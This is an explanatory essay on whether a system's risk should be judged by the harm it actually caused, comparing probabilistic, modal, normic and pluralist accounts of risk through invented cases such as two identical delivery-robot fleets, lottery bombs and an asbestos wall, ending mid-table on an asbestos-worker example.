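# Whether the Risk of a System Should Be Judged by the Harm It Actually Caused

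## What does it mean to judge a system's risk by the harm it caused?

Risk assessment is the practice of estimating how likely a system, substance or activity is to cause harm, and how bad that harm would be. Engineers do it before they open a bridge, regulators before they license a drug, and insurers before they set a premium. Once something has been in use for a while, they also have a record of whether it has hurt people. Philosophers, statisticians, psychologists and legal scholars disagree about how much that record should count. A dangerous system can run for years without hurting anyone, and a reasonably safe one can kill somebody in its first week. The dispute now extends to artificial intelligence. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the International AI Safety Report 2026 on both the "real-world harm" that general-purpose AI systems already cause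 and further risks that "have not yet materialized".

Two invented firms, Alder and Birch, run delivery robots on the pavements of the same city. Their robots are the same model, run the same software, and cover the same routes for the same number of hours. Each fleet has a 1 in 100 chance per year of seriously injuring someone, and we assume for simplicity that no fleet injures more than one person in a year. This year an Alder robot runs into a pedestrian and breaks her hip, while Birch's robots injure nobody. Was Alder's fleet riskier than Birch's?

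Both answers have some support, because the fleets were identical but only one of them put a woman in hospital. Chance can explain that difference without any hidden difference between the robots. If accidents in the two fleets are independent, exactly one fleet will injure someone in about one year in fifty (2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198).

### Harm, hazard, exposure and risk

Harm is actual damage to people, property or rights, such as the broken hip. It can occur without anyone being able to detect it afterwards. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines a chemical that raises the rate of lung cancer among 1,000 people from 10.0 to 10.5 per cent. About five of them fall ill because of it, but no one can detect this from the records because such a small rise looks just like random variation.

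A hazard is a feature of a system or substance that could cause harm, whether or not it ever has. A heavy robot moving among pedestrians is a hazard, and Birch's robots are as heavy as Alder's. The International Labour Organization's *Clarification on terminology* gives the example of a disease-causing microorganism. The organism is the hazard, and the risk depends on how likely it is to make someone ill and how ill they would be.

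Exposure is the amount of use, time or contact during which harm could have occurred. If each fleet drives 200,000 kilometres a year, a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a serious injury works out to one per 20 million kilometres. A firm that left half its robots unused would roughly halve its yearly risk without making any robot safer. In *AI-Related Risk*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) use the word slightly differently, to mean the people and property that a harm could reach. They note that even a minor hazard can carry a high risk when enough people are exposed to it. They also count vulnerability, meaning how susceptible those people are to harm. A bump that only bruises a teenager may break an old woman's hip.

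Risk, in the standard technical usage, puts together the probability of a harm and its severity. The IEC's *risk* (2013), an entry in the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, has this definition, and the European Union's AI Act has almost the same words. Britain's Office for Product Safety and Standards builds the hazard into its version: in the OPSS's *Risk Lexicon*, risk is a function of the level of a hazard and the likelihood that it will cause harm. Analysts usually put the two parts together by multiplying them. For either fleet:

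risk = probability × severity = 0.01 × 1 serious injury = 0.01 serious injuries a year

If an insurer puts the cost of a serious injury at £500,000, the same calculation gives an expected cost of £5,000 a year. Alder and Birch get identical figures, which don't take the collision into account. Including it would mean replacing the probability of a serious injury with the number that occurred, which would give Alder a risk of 1 serious injury and Birch a risk of 0. Next year both figures might be 0, even if the same robots are still using the same pavements.

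Not everybody accepts multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), this rule entered risk analysis with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, and it conflicts with a common kind of caution. A 1 in 1,000 probability that one person dies comes to 0.001 expected deaths, while a 1 in 100,000 probability that fifty people die comes to only 0.0005. Under this rule, the second risk is preferable, so anyone who wants to avoid the larger disaster no matter what has to reject the rule.

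Others doubt that severity belongs in the ordinary idea of risk. In *Varieties of Risk*, Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020) compare a plane crash with having to sit next to an irritating passenger. The crash is so much worse that its probability times severity could well be higher, but they think it would be misleading to tell a traveller that the crash is the greater risk. Ordinary speakers seem to mean probability when they talk about risk. This doesn't affect the comparison between Alder and Birch, because the feared injury is equally severe in both fleets, so any disagreement about which was riskier must be about the probability.

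The disagreement is also about when to judge a system's risk and with what information. An ex ante judgement uses only what could be known before the outcome, while an ex post judgement also uses the outcome itself. The date of writing doesn't matter, so an investigator writing in December can still make an ex ante judgement of Alder by asking what the firm's engineers could have said in January.

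The two kinds of judgement can contradict each other. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone must decide whether to reinforce a bridge before a single, very heavy transport crosses it. Without reinforcement, the bridge has a 50 per cent chance of falling. The decision-maker does not reinforce it, and the bridge holds. Utilitarians who judge a choice by its actual result must call this one right, which runs against most people's moral intuitions. Utilitarians who weigh each possible result by its probability will call it wrong if reinforcement would have cost less than half the value of what a collapse would have destroyed.

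### Three readings of "1 in 100"

Evidential probability is how strongly a given body of evidence supports a claim. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), the clues in a criminal investigation may support one suspect's guilt more strongly than another's, whatever the detectives think and whoever did it. Ebert and colleagues hold that every judgement of risk involves some body of evidence, typically the speaker's own. On this reading, "1 in 100" is how strongly January's test results and maintenance logs supported the claim that the fleet would injure someone. The collision doesn't change that figure, because it wasn't part of January's evidence. December's evidence includes the collision, so on that evidence it is certain that Alder injured someone this year, and the probability of an injury next year may have changed too. A manager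 who says that the risk "turned out higher than we thought" may only be comparing December's figure with January's.

Chance is an objective probability that can change over time and doesn't depend on what anyone knows. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, the philosopher David Lewis describes a walker who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every fork. The walker's chance of reaching the centre by noon is 42 per cent at the start, 26 per cent at 11:30 after some bad turns, and 78 per cent at 11:45. It is 100 per cent from 11:49, when the walker arrives. Alder's chance of injuring someone this year changed in a similar way. It was 1 per cent in January, much higher when the robot was a metre from the pedestrian, and 100 per cent from the moment of impact. The later values don't change what the chance was in January. Lewis gives the example of a coin that lands heads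 at noon. Someone who learns the result that afternoon has no reason to revise their belief that heads had a 50 per cent chance just before the toss.

Someone who wants the outcome to settle the chance could argue that the state of the world in January already fixed that Alder's robot would hit the pedestrian. In that case Alder's chance was 1 all along, Birch's was 0, and the example's assumption that they were equal is false. But Lewis thinks that even a coin toss depends on chance, because air resistance depends partly on chemical bonds that form and break by chance. What a robot does on a crowded pavement presumably depends on chance at least as much. Even if everything was fixed, the collision would have revealed Alder's chance without raising it.

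Observed frequency is the number of harms divided by the exposure in which they occurred, so an outcome does alter it. After one year, Alder's frequency is one injury in one fleet-year and Birch's is none in one. Together they have one in two fleet-years. None of these is close to 1 in 100, and a single fleet-year could not have produced that figure, just as a coin tossed once must show a frequency of heads of 0 or 1, whether or not it is fair. Some philosophers, the finite frequentists, nevertheless identify probability with the actual frequency in some finite class of cases, so they can say that Alder's fleet was literally riskier. But their view implies that every coin tossed an odd number of times is biased, because heads cannot have come up exactly half the time. They also have to choose a unit of exposure and a class of cases. The single collision is one injury per fleet-year, one per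 200,000 kilometres, or one per however many crossings the fleet made, and if Alder and Birch belong in one class, the difference between them disappears.

Most writers on probability treat a frequency as evidence for a probability, not as the probability itself. Lewis argues that if every toss in a long series has the same chance of heads, there is still some chance of getting any frequency of heads, which would be impossible if chance and frequency were the same thing. In technological risk analysis, as Hansson describes it, a probability is an objective frequency or a propensity (a tendency in the set-up itself), not merely somebody's degree of belief. But the frequencies engineers rely on come from long experience with a component, and one year of one fleet is very little experience.

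### What the risk was, what the outcome shows, and what should follow

After an accident, people say things like "it hurt someone, so it was dangerous, so they should pay". That sentence combines a claim about how large the risk was, an inference from the outcome to the risk, and a demand about what somebody should do. A person can reject the claim that Alder's fleet was riskier and still accept that the collision is evidence about the risk and that Alder should pay.

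Suppose a city official licenses both fleets and is asked whether Alder's was riskier. She says no, because the two had the same chance of an injury in January and the same evidence supported the same estimate for each. Anyone who disagrees with her would have to equate probability with observed frequency, or adopt something like the modal account of risk, which holds that an event is riskier the less the actual world would have to change for it to happen.

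The official says the collision is evidence about the robots' risk. The example stipulates that the chance of injury is 1 in 100, but she can only estimate it. Perhaps in January she was 90 per cent confident that this model of robot has a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of injuring someone, and 10 per cent confident that it has a flaw which makes the chance 5.5 per cent. Her overall probability is the average of the two chances, weighted by her confidence in each, which is how Lewis combines beliefs about chances: 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%. An injury is much more likely if the flaw exists, so the collision should make her more confident that it does, and Bayesian updating gives the size of the increase. But Birch runs the same model, so whatever she learns about the robots from the collision applies to both fleets. She has no reason to raise her estimate for Alder alone unless an inspection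 finds something specific to Alder, such as skipped brake checks.

Car makers learned from accidents in this way when they introduced airbags on a large scale around 1990. Engineers had first run crash tests with dummies of many sizes, including ones representing infants and pregnant women, and adjusted the design. The airbags still injured a considerable number of people, most of them slightly. From these accidents, engineers learned of a danger that had existed before anyone was hurt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they studied the accidents and made such injuries substantially rarer and less severe.

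The official can conclude from the collision that the chance was probably higher than 1 in 100 without contradicting herself. She is treating the collision as evidence of how large the risk was, and she raises her estimate equally for both fleets. The collision did not determine the risk, just as a thermometer reading is evidence that a room is warm but does not make it warm. Such evidence can also mislead, since a fair coin sometimes lands heads nine times out of ten.

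She again says yes when asked whether anything should follow from the injury, but what follows for Alder and Birch depends on the type of consequence. The pedestrian has hospital bills and lost wages, and there is a decent case that Alder should pay for them because its robot hit her, even if Alder took no greater risk than Birch. On this view, Birch owes her nothing. A new speed limit for robots, however, would be meant to prevent the next injury. It would rest on the revised estimate, so it should bind Birch as much as Alder. Blame is harder to settle. If Alder did nothing that Birch did not also do, the firms differ only in how things happened to turn out, which philosophers call outcome luck. Whether such luck can make one firm more blameworthy than another is disputed.

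The city doesn't even have to make the fleet that caused an injury pay for it. It could charge every fleet its expected cost, £5,000 a year at the original estimate, and put the money into a fund that compensates injured pedestrians. A hundred such fleets would contribute £500,000 a year, enough to cover the one serious injury a year that the estimate predicts on average. Alder and Birch would then pay the same amount, and the pedestrian would still be compensated. Someone who prefers this arrangement to making Alder pay disagrees with the official about who should bear the cost of an accident, but may fully agree with her about how risky the two fleets were.

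## If the harm happened, was the risk high all along?

The city official held that Alder's fleet was no riskier than Birch's, because both had the same chance of injuring someone. The modal account of risk implies that she was wrong. On that account, the less the actual world would have to change for an event to happen, the higher its risk. An Alder robot did hit the pedestrian, so nothing would have to change, and the risk of that collision was as high as a risk can be, even though its probability in January was only about 1 in 100.

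The philosopher Duncan Pritchard proposed the account in 2015. His best-known argument for it is about two bombs that will almost certainly never explode, and he did not argue from past accidents.

### Two bombs with the same odds

In both cases, which Ebert and colleagues retell, an evil scientist has hidden a bomb in a populated area and nobody can find it in time. The lottery bomb will explode if six particular numbers between 1 and 49 come up in the next national lottery draw. The coincidence bomb will explode only if the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by at least ten furlongs, the worst team left in the FA Cup beats the best one by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously says a complete sentence in Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard stipulates that each bomb has a 1 in 14 million chance of exploding.

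If risk is probability, the bombs are equally risky. Pritchard thinks the lottery bomb is far riskier, and that anyone forced to choose should prefer the coincidence bomb. A few coloured balls falling differently would set off the lottery bomb, whereas a great deal would have to be different for the Queen to start speaking Polish. Philosophers put this in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been, and call a world close if it closely resembles the actual one. On the modal account, the risk of an event depends on how close the closest world where it happens is to the actual one, not on how many such worlds there are.

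Ebert and colleagues checked whether other people share Pritchard's reaction. They described both bombs to 105 people in an online survey and asked which situation they would rather be in. Fifty-five chose the coincidence bomb, 17 chose the lottery bomb, and 33 had no clear preference. But most said the two bombs were equally risky, and only about one in three judged the coincidence bomb less risky. Even among the 55 who preferred the coincidence bomb, 38 per cent rated the two risks as equal.

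The third who agreed with Pritchard may not have been thinking about closeness, either. Pritchard's figure for the coincidence bomb is hard to believe. A bookmaker quoted Ebert and colleagues odds of 5,000 to 1 on a ten-goal win by a weak team over a strong one. If all three events were about that unlikely, and independent of one another, the probability of an explosion would be about 1 in 125 billion. Anyone who substitutes a figure like that for Pritchard's will call the coincidence bomb less risky simply because they think an explosion is less probable.

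It is also easier to imagine six numbers coming up than to imagine the horse, the football and the Polish, and people tend to overestimate the probability of what they can easily imagine. Hirvelä and Paterson (2024), in *A unified theory of risk*, doubt this explanation. They argue that people usually abandon such mental shortcuts once they know the facts, and that everyone here knows the probabilities. But this argument assumes that people believe the probabilities a philosopher has given them.

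A bigger lottery poses a problem for Pritchard's modal account. Suppose the six numbers come from a range of 1 to 99, so that the probability of an explosion is roughly one in a billion. Most people would much rather live near this bomb than near the original lottery bomb. But an explosion still requires only six balls to fall differently, so the modal account seems to make the two bombs equally risky. Ebert and colleagues add that if the bigger lottery drew only five balls, an explosion would arguably count as riskier than in the original lottery despite being less probable. The bomb examples give the modal account modest support at best, since it explains a reaction that a minority shares but fails to explain one that nearly everybody would have.

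### The asbestos wall

The verdict on Alder follows from how the account measures risk. No world resembles the actual world more closely than the actual world itself does. So if something is true, the closest world in which it is true is the actual one, and it was at maximal risk of being true.

Ebert and colleagues regard this as a serious problem. They illustrate it with someone in Western Australia who wants to drill into a wall of a 1970s house and wonders how great the risk is that the wall contains asbestos. On the modal account, the risk is maximal if the wall contains asbestos and lower if it doesn't. A low risk therefore entails that there is no asbestos, so she cannot call the risk low without taking a view on the thing she is unsure about. Jurors face the same difficulty when they consider the risk that a defendant identified by two independent eyewitnesses is innocent. The risk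 is low if he committed the crime and the witnesses are reliable, but maximal if he is innocent, however convincing they were.

In *Reverse-Engineering Risk*, O'Sullivan and Mace (2024) imagine that the driller has a neighbour who is about to drill into a similar wall. He has the same evidence as she does, but only her wall contains asbestos. On the modal account, her risk is higher than his, even though both ought to take the same precautions. Alder and Birch are much like these neighbours, except that in January their accidents had not yet happened.

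This difference affects whether the risk was high all along. The asbestos was in the wall before the driller picked up her drill, so the modal risk was already maximal. With Alder, the answer depends on whether claims about the future can be true in advance. If it was already true in January that an Alder robot would injure someone that year, the risk was maximal from the start. Some philosophers, following Aristotle, deny that claims about an unsettled future are true or false yet. They could say that worlds with and without a collision were equally close in January, and that the risk became maximal only when the collision happened. Grossi (2025), in *Are all truths maximally risky?*, considers this response but doesn't adopt it, partly because critics of the modal account can change their examples to be about the past. Chance, as Lewis understands it, doesn't require us to choose between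 these views, because the chance of a collision was 1 per cent in January even if it was already true that one would happen.

Pritchard replied to the asbestos objection in 2022. As O'Sullivan and Mace describe his reply, he distinguishes the actual risk, which depends on the facts, from a reasonable assessment of the risk, which depends on the evidence. A driller with good evidence that the builders used no asbestos can reasonably judge the risk to be low. If there is asbestos after all, she has made a reasonable mistake. People often make reasonable mistakes about objective matters, and Pritchard sees no reason why risk should be an exception.

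Martin Smith, who helped raise the original objection, answered in 2023 that this leaves the driller no better off. As O'Sullivan and Mace explain his point, she can reasonably judge the modal risk to be low only if she can reasonably judge that there is no asbestos. Suppose a builder advises her to go ahead as long as the risk is low. She can't use that advice unless she can reasonably judge that the wall is free of asbestos, and if she can judge that, she already has her reason to drill and doesn't need the advice.

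The charge of redundancy is a little too strong, because someone who reasonably believes her wall is free of asbestos might still want to know how easily she could be wrong. But Smith is right that the advice is unusable for anyone who can't tell, and those are the people who most need an estimate of risk. Suppose a surveyor has found asbestos in 20 out of 100 similar houses. The driller can't conclude that her wall is clear, but she can weigh a 20 per cent probability of asbestos against the price of a laboratory test. The modal account gives her no such figure. On that account, the risk is maximal if the test would come back positive and lower if it wouldn't.

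The account is a little more useful to designers. Hirvelä points out in *Metaphysics of risk and luck* that it favours measures that move unwanted events further from the actual world. For example, Alder might fit its robots with a second brake that works when the main one fails, so that two things would have to go wrong before a robot hit anyone. But a second brake also makes a collision less probable, so Alder's engineers would have a reason to fit it even without considering possible worlds.

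### Can every truth have been maximally risky?

Grossi accepts that all truths are maximally risky and thinks this is less strange than it looks. He argues that if somebody gets shot, she was not safe from being shot, whatever her evidence suggested. On this view, a person is safe from a harm only if it happens in no close possible world, and the actual world is one of the close ones. Grossi treats risk as the opposite of safety, so any harm that happened must have been risky.

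He also argues that if the asbestos objection were a good reason to reject the modal notion of risk, it would be an equally good reason to reject the notion of safety. People can't judge that they are safe from asbestos in a wall without taking a view on whether the wall contains any.

The argument from safety correctly shows that there was some risk, but it doesn't show that the risk was maximal, because safety in this sense is all or nothing. The official can agree that the pedestrian was not safe from Alder's robots. The people who walked past Birch's robots were not safe in this sense either, since the two fleets were identical and either could easily have injured someone.

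Grossi gets from some risk to high risk by way of counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen if something else did. Take a bad jumper who would fall into a stream if he tried to leap across it. If he does jump, the risk that he falls in is high, even if he believes that he is an excellent jumper. Grossi generalises this into a rule:

If B would happen if A did, and A does happen, then there is a high risk of B.

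Under this rule, A and B can be the same event. It is trivially true that if a robot hit the pedestrian, then a robot would hit the pedestrian. A robot did hit her, so the rule implies that the risk of this was high.

Grossi supports the rule with a variation on the asbestos wall. John wonders about the risk that nuclear waste is buried in his garden. There is waste there, and it gives off enough radiation to kill anyone who lives in the house for a month. John has lived there longer than that, so he is clearly at high risk of dying from radiation poisoning. Grossi asks how there can be a low risk that the waste exists if there is a high risk that John will die from it.

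John's risk of dying from buried waste can't be high while the probability that the waste is there is low, if both estimates use the same information. Suppose that, on John's information, the probability of buried waste is 1 in 1,000. Since the waste would certainly kill him, the probability that he will die from it is also 1 in 1,000. Someone who has dug up the garden and found the waste would put both probabilities at 1. The two differ only if we estimate the risk of death knowing about the waste, then estimate the risk of waste as if we didn't. Most people probably do this when they read the story, because they learn at the start that the waste is there. John's case therefore doesn't support the claim that the risk was high regardless of what anyone knew.

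Grossi needs a further step to show that all truths are equally risky. Suppose a suspicious parcel arrives after the radio has reported that a terrorist is sending explosives by post. The terrorist is Ted Kaczynski. If the parcel were from the man on the radio, it would be from Kaczynski, and vice versa, so the risk that it came from one can't differ from the risk that it came from the other. In general, Grossi argues, two claims have the same risk if each would be true if the other were. Any two true claims meet this condition on the standard account of counterfactuals, which looks to the closest world where the supposition is true, because for a true supposition that is the actual world. All truths therefore have the same risk as a truth of logic, which is the highest risk possible.

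The parcel example works because the two descriptions fit the same man, but many pairs of truths are unrelated. Suppose the pedestrian hit by the robot had porridge for breakfast. On this principle, "she had porridge" and "a robot hit her" are equivalent simply because both are true. Each was also as risky as the claim that either a robot hit her or it didn't, which was certain to be true. Anyone who doubts that all truths are maximally risky will doubt the principle for the same reason.

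Grossi acknowledges that his arguments from counterfactuals depend on the closeness analysis. Some philosophers now think that the truth of a counterfactual depends on probabilities instead. He concedes that if they are right, his rule would be about probabilistic risk, not modal risk. His defence shows that someone who already accepts the modal notion can consistently accept its strangest consequence, but it gives the official no reason to adopt that notion when she licenses robots.

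### Dice, lottery tickets and the unified theory

The claim that every truth was maximally risky also clashes with ordinary comparisons of risk. Hirvelä and Paterson imagine a fair die that lands on 6. The risk that it would land on some number from 1 to 5 was surely greater than the risk that it would land on 6, but the modal account implies the opposite, because it did land on 6. They also imagine two dice, one with six sides and one with twelve, where a 1 on either die costs the thrower a lot of money. Throwing the six-sided die seems riskier, but if both dice land on 1, the modal account makes the throws equally risky.

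Hirvelä gives a similar case with a lottery of a million tickets. Yen buys 999,999 of them and Triss buys the last one, which wins. Because Yen lost, the modal account implies that her risk of losing was higher than Triss's. It also implies that buying all those tickets did not reduce Yen's risk.

Grossi replies by supposing that Yen mortgaged her house to pay for the tickets. Now that Triss has won, the risk that Yen will lose her house is extremely high. Grossi argues that it would be odd to say this and also that the risk of losing the lottery was very low, when losing the lottery is the only reason she might lose the house. But this argument has the same flaw as the story about John's garden. Before the draw, Yen had a 1 in a million probability of losing the lottery, and so at most a 1 in a million probability of losing the house because of it. After the draw, both probabilities are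 much higher.

Grossi also says that probabilistic reasoning drives our reactions to the dice and the lottery, so those reactions can't count against a different notion of risk. This is fair if he claims only that modal risk exists alongside probabilistic risk. But then he can't also claim that the modal account describes what gamblers and insurers mean by "risk."

Some examples count against the modal account even if we ignore the actual outcome. Hirvelä imagines a throw of a fair 20-sided die, where one player loses €5 on a 2 and the other loses €5 on anything above 1. The die lands on 1, so neither player loses. The first player had a 1 in 20 probability of losing and the second had 19 in 20. On the modal account they ran the same risk, because the world where the die lands on 2 is as close as the world where it lands on 3 or any higher number. Risk on this account depends only on how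 close the nearest world with the harm is, so adding further ways to lose makes no difference.

Hirvelä and Paterson try to repair this with what they call the unified theory of risk. It counts all the worlds in which a harm happens, and it gives more weight to the closer ones. Each world first gets a closeness score, which is 1 for the actual world. Dividing each score by the total of all the scores gives that world's risk value, and the risk of a harm is the sum of the risk values of the worlds in which it happens. Their worked example has five worlds, with scores of 1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to 3. We can add two harms to it, a fire that happens only in the actual world and a flood that doesn't happen but would have happened in the two nearest alternatives:

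| World | Closeness | Risk value | Fire | Flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual world | 1.0 | 0.33 | yes | no |
| World 1 | 0.7 | 0.23 | no | yes |
| World 2 | 0.7 | 0.23 | no | yes |
| World 3 | 0.5 | 0.17 | no | no |
| World 4 | 0.1 | 0.03 | no | no |

The fire has a risk of 0.33 and the flood about 0.47. So a harm that never happened can have been riskier than one that did, and two harms that happened can differ in risk. Risks also add up, as they should for the 20-sided die.

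The actual outcome still matters, however. Hirvelä and Paterson say that the lottery bomb is riskier than the coincidence bomb if neither explodes. If the horse, the football team and the Queen all did what was needed to set off the coincidence bomb, Hirvelä and Paterson's theory would make that bomb the riskier one. They accept this because they think our reaction to the bombs depends on what we take the actual world to be like.

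How much the actual outcome affects the risk depends on the closeness scores given to the other possible worlds. Suppose there are a hundred possible worlds, including the actual one, which scores 1. Alder's fleet injures someone only in the actual world, and Birch's does so only in one of the others. If every non-actual world has a closeness of 0.9, the scores add up to 1 + 99 × 0.9 = 90.1. Alder's risk is then 1/90.1, or 1.11 per cent, and Birch's is 0.9/90.1, or 1.00 per cent. If every non-actual world has a closeness of 0.1, the total is 10.9. Alder's risk is then 9.2 per cent and Birch's 0.9 per cent, a tenfold difference between two fleets of identical robots. The theory doesn't specify which scores are right, and Hirvelä mentions giving the actual world a much greater weight as an option. Until someone can justify a particular weight, the official can't use the theory to work out how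 much riskier Alder's fleet was, or to explain why the collision should affect its past risk at all.

### Normal and abnormal accidents

Ebert and colleagues developed an alternative, the normic account, that keeps Pritchard's verdict on the bombs but doesn't make every truth maximally risky. It ranks possible worlds by how normal they are, given the evidence, instead of by how close they are. An event is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. When a car doesn't start, there must be some reason, such as a dead battery. When six particular numbers come up in a fair lottery, no special explanation is needed, because some six numbers had to come up. The lottery bomb could therefore explode without anything abnormal happening, but the coincidence bomb could not.

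The actual world is always the closest world to itself, but it need not be among the most normal ones, since abnormal things often happen. A wall can therefore contain asbestos even though the risk that it did was low. On this account, Alder and Birch were equally risky in January, because the same evidence was available about both fleets and an injury in either would have needed as much explanation.

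Hirvelä and Paterson object that the normic account has a problem similar to the modal account's. On the normic account, anything that happens in one of the most normal worlds is maximally risky. When someone tosses a fair coin, heads and tails are both perfectly normal, so each has the maximal risk, the same as "heads or tails", which is certain.

Smith (2026), in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, answers by extending the scale. The original normic account measured only how much explanation an event would need if it happened. He proposes also measuring how much explanation it would need if it didn't happen. Suppose you wake up with the curtains drawn and no idea of the weather. Neither rain nor its absence would need explanation, so the risk of rain is in the middle of the scale. Then you hear drops against the window and find a soaked umbrella by the door. Now the absence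 of rain would need explanation, so the risk of rain is higher. On this scale, heads and tails both move to the middle, and only what is true in every world compatible with the evidence has the maximal risk.

This deals with the coin, but normic risks still don't add up. On the normic account, rolling a 5, rolling a 6 and rolling either of them all have the same middling risk. Smith accepts this. He says that probabilities add up, but that insisting every legitimate kind of risk must do so comes close to assuming that the normic account is false.

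Smith also argues that if risks add up, the total must be divided among the possible outcomes, and that this undermines the unified theory. In his example, a man picks a revolver at random from a huge pile containing a single bullet, spins the cylinder, points the gun at an innocent person and pulls the trigger. This is plainly outrageous, and Smith thinks the natural explanation is that the man imposes a high risk of death. But with a million six-chamber revolvers, the probability that the gun fires is 1 in 6 million. The unified theory has to give much the same figure, because the bullet is equally likely to be in any chamber and the risks must add up to 1. If the gun doesn't fire, the extra weight the theory gives the actual world goes to the chamber that holds the bullet, which makes the risk to the victim slightly lower. The theory also implies that the lottery bomb becomes less risky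 than the coincidence bomb once the lottery is big enough, contrary to what Pritchard claimed.

Smith has shown that the unified theory stays very close to the probabilistic theory in exactly the cases that were supposed to refute the latter, but not that the man with the revolver imposes a high risk. We might condemn the man because he knowingly exposes someone to death for no good reason, which would be wrong even if the probability were tiny. A driver may create a similar probability of killing someone, but she does so for a good reason, to get where she is going.

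Hirvelä and Paterson also object to the normic account with an example about dry spaghetti. If you hold a strand at both ends and bend it until it snaps, it breaks into three or more pieces, which reputedly puzzled Richard Feynman. Someone who has broken enough strands knows that the next one will do the same. Yet the result still calls for an explanation, so the normic account seems to count it as a low risk. A defender could reply that the person wants to know how spaghetti breaks in general, and that nothing special needs to have happened to this strand. After dozens of broken strands, a clean break in two would be the abnormal event. This reply seems right, but it shows that the account depends on separating two kinds of explanation that people easily confuse.

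### More than one kind of risk

Pluralists about risk think that the word covers more than one legitimate notion, so more than one of the competing accounts can be correct. They disagree about which notions to admit. Ebert and colleagues accept probabilistic and normic risk but reject modal risk because of the asbestos wall case. Grossi accepts both modal and probabilistic risk. O'Sullivan and Mace accept all three and assign each to a different purpose.

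Hirvelä and Paterson complain that pluralism doesn't tell us which notion of risk to use in a given case, or how to calculate risk when a problem involves more than one notion. O'Sullivan and Mace offer an answer to the first complaint. In their main example, a woman with no symptoms of heart disease wonders whether to run a marathon. She can't easily work out the probability that someone exactly like her will die, but she can see that her death would be abnormal, given what she knows. They conclude that normic risk is the most useful kind for everyday decisions like hers.

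A city council deciding whether to hold the marathon, however, needs to know how probable a death is. If about 1 runner in 100,000 dies of cardiac arrest and 10,000 people take part, the probability that somebody will die is roughly 10 per cent. The death of any particular runner would be abnormal, so the normic risk that some runner dies is also low. Knowing this doesn't help the council decide how many defibrillators to buy. O'Sullivan and Mace say that decisions about many people over a long time should be based on probability.

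The official who licenses delivery robots is in the council's position. If the city had a thousand fleets like Alder's, she should expect about ten serious injuries a year, even if each one would need a special explanation. She can accept that normic risk is a real notion and still refuse to base her licensing decisions on it.

Modal risk has the smallest role. O'Sullivan and Mace give the example of an undetected asteroid on course for Earth. In one sense, a collision is high risk, although nobody has any evidence of it. They think only a notion of risk that doesn't depend on evidence can capture this, and that modal risk is such a notion. But chance doesn't depend on evidence either. The chance of an impact can be high before anyone has seen the asteroid, and it can still be below 1 even if the asteroid eventually hits. Similarly, Grossi is right that asbestos in a wall raises the occupants'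 risk of cancer whatever they know about it. It also raises their chance of getting cancer, which for most of them presumably stays well below 1, including for some who later fall ill.

Pluralism therefore lets Pritchard's supporters say that the risk of Alder's collision was maximal, as long as they mean modal risk. Their opponents can accept this and still deny that the probability in January was ever higher than 1 in 100. But the supporters can't use the maximal risk as a further finding against Alder. Modal risk is maximal for anything that actually happened, so calling it maximal here adds no information about the robots beyond the fact that one of them hit somebody.

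## Is risk fixed by what was known then or by what is known now?

In January, the city official put the chance of a serious injury at 1 in 100 for each fleet. By December, she knows that an Alder robot hit a pedestrian, and she may also have learned more about the robots. If someone now asks her how risky Alder's fleet was in January, she has to decide how much of this information to use.

### Two bettors and one coin

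*An objection to the modal account of risk* (Smith, 2023) describes a man and a woman who have both bet on heads. The coin has landed, but only the woman has looked at it. The man says there is a high risk that it landed tails. The woman, who saw heads, says there is no risk of that. Both seem to be right.

If the claim "the coin landed tails" had a single level of risk, one of them would have to be wrong. The woman could hardly be the one who is wrong, since she has better evidence and anyone else with money on the toss would rather ask her. But if the better-informed person is always right about risk, then the right judgment about any event is that of someone who knows whether it happened. That person will put the risk at the maximum if it did and at the minimum if it didn't. A claim's risk would then depend only on whether the claim is true, which is what critics of the modal account complained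 about in the case of the asbestos wall.

Smith avoids this by treating risk as a relation between a claim and a body of evidence. The risk of tails is high relative to the man's evidence and zero relative to the woman's, just as two people facing each other across a street can disagree about whether the bank is on the left and both be correct. People sometimes say which evidence they mean, as in "given what I've heard, there's a high risk of food poisoning at this restaurant".

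This doesn't make risk a matter of opinion, because people can misjudge their own evidence. In *Knowledge, Risk, and Wrongdoing*, Johnson (2011) imagines a driver who overtakes on a blind bend and thinks she is very unlikely to meet another car. But she knows that she usually meets about twenty cars in ten minutes on this road and that she will spend at least twenty seconds in the wrong lane. If cars arrive at random, these facts give her a nearly even chance of meeting one, whatever she believes.

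### The double-headed coin

Smith then supposes that the coin has two heads, though neither bettor knows it. In a sense, the man was wrong to say that there was a high risk of tails, even though nothing in his evidence counted against it. Smith concludes that we sometimes judge a risk relative to the speaker's evidence together with certain significant facts about the world, which he calls a "semi-objective" reading. This reading also fits an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which someone doesn't know whether a grass snake is poisonous. She is uncertain, but there is no risk that it will poison her, because grass snakes have no poison.

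The man can still insist he was talking about his own evidence. If he thought 1 per cent of such coins have two heads, his probability of tails was 0.99 × 0.5 = 49.5 per cent, and he didn't miscalculate.

On either reading, Smith leaves out how the coin landed. Otherwise a low risk would guarantee that the event didn't happen, and low-risk events sometimes happen. But many other facts also help determine the result, such as the exact force of the thumb. One reason to include the coin's two heads and exclude the thumb's force is that the two heads will also affect every later toss. For someone looking back at a dangerous substance or machine, a sensible rule is to include its lasting properties, which affected everyone who was exposed to it in the same way.

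### An asbestos worker seen from three standpoints

Suppose that a hundred men insulate pipes with asbestos in a shipyard, breathing the same dust for the same number of years. Doctors have reported a few suspicious cases but proved nothing. A careful reader of those reports would put each man's probability of dying from the dust at 1 in 1,000. Decades later, studies of other shipyards show that this much dust kills about 1 man in 10. By then, ten of the hundred have died from it, including Walter. Ray, who worked next to him, has died of old age. These figures are invented.

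An investigator who wants to know how great each man's risk was when he started can take one of three standpoints:

| Information used | Walter's risk | Ray's risk |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence of the time | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Later knowledge of the hazard, without the men's fates | 10% | 10% |
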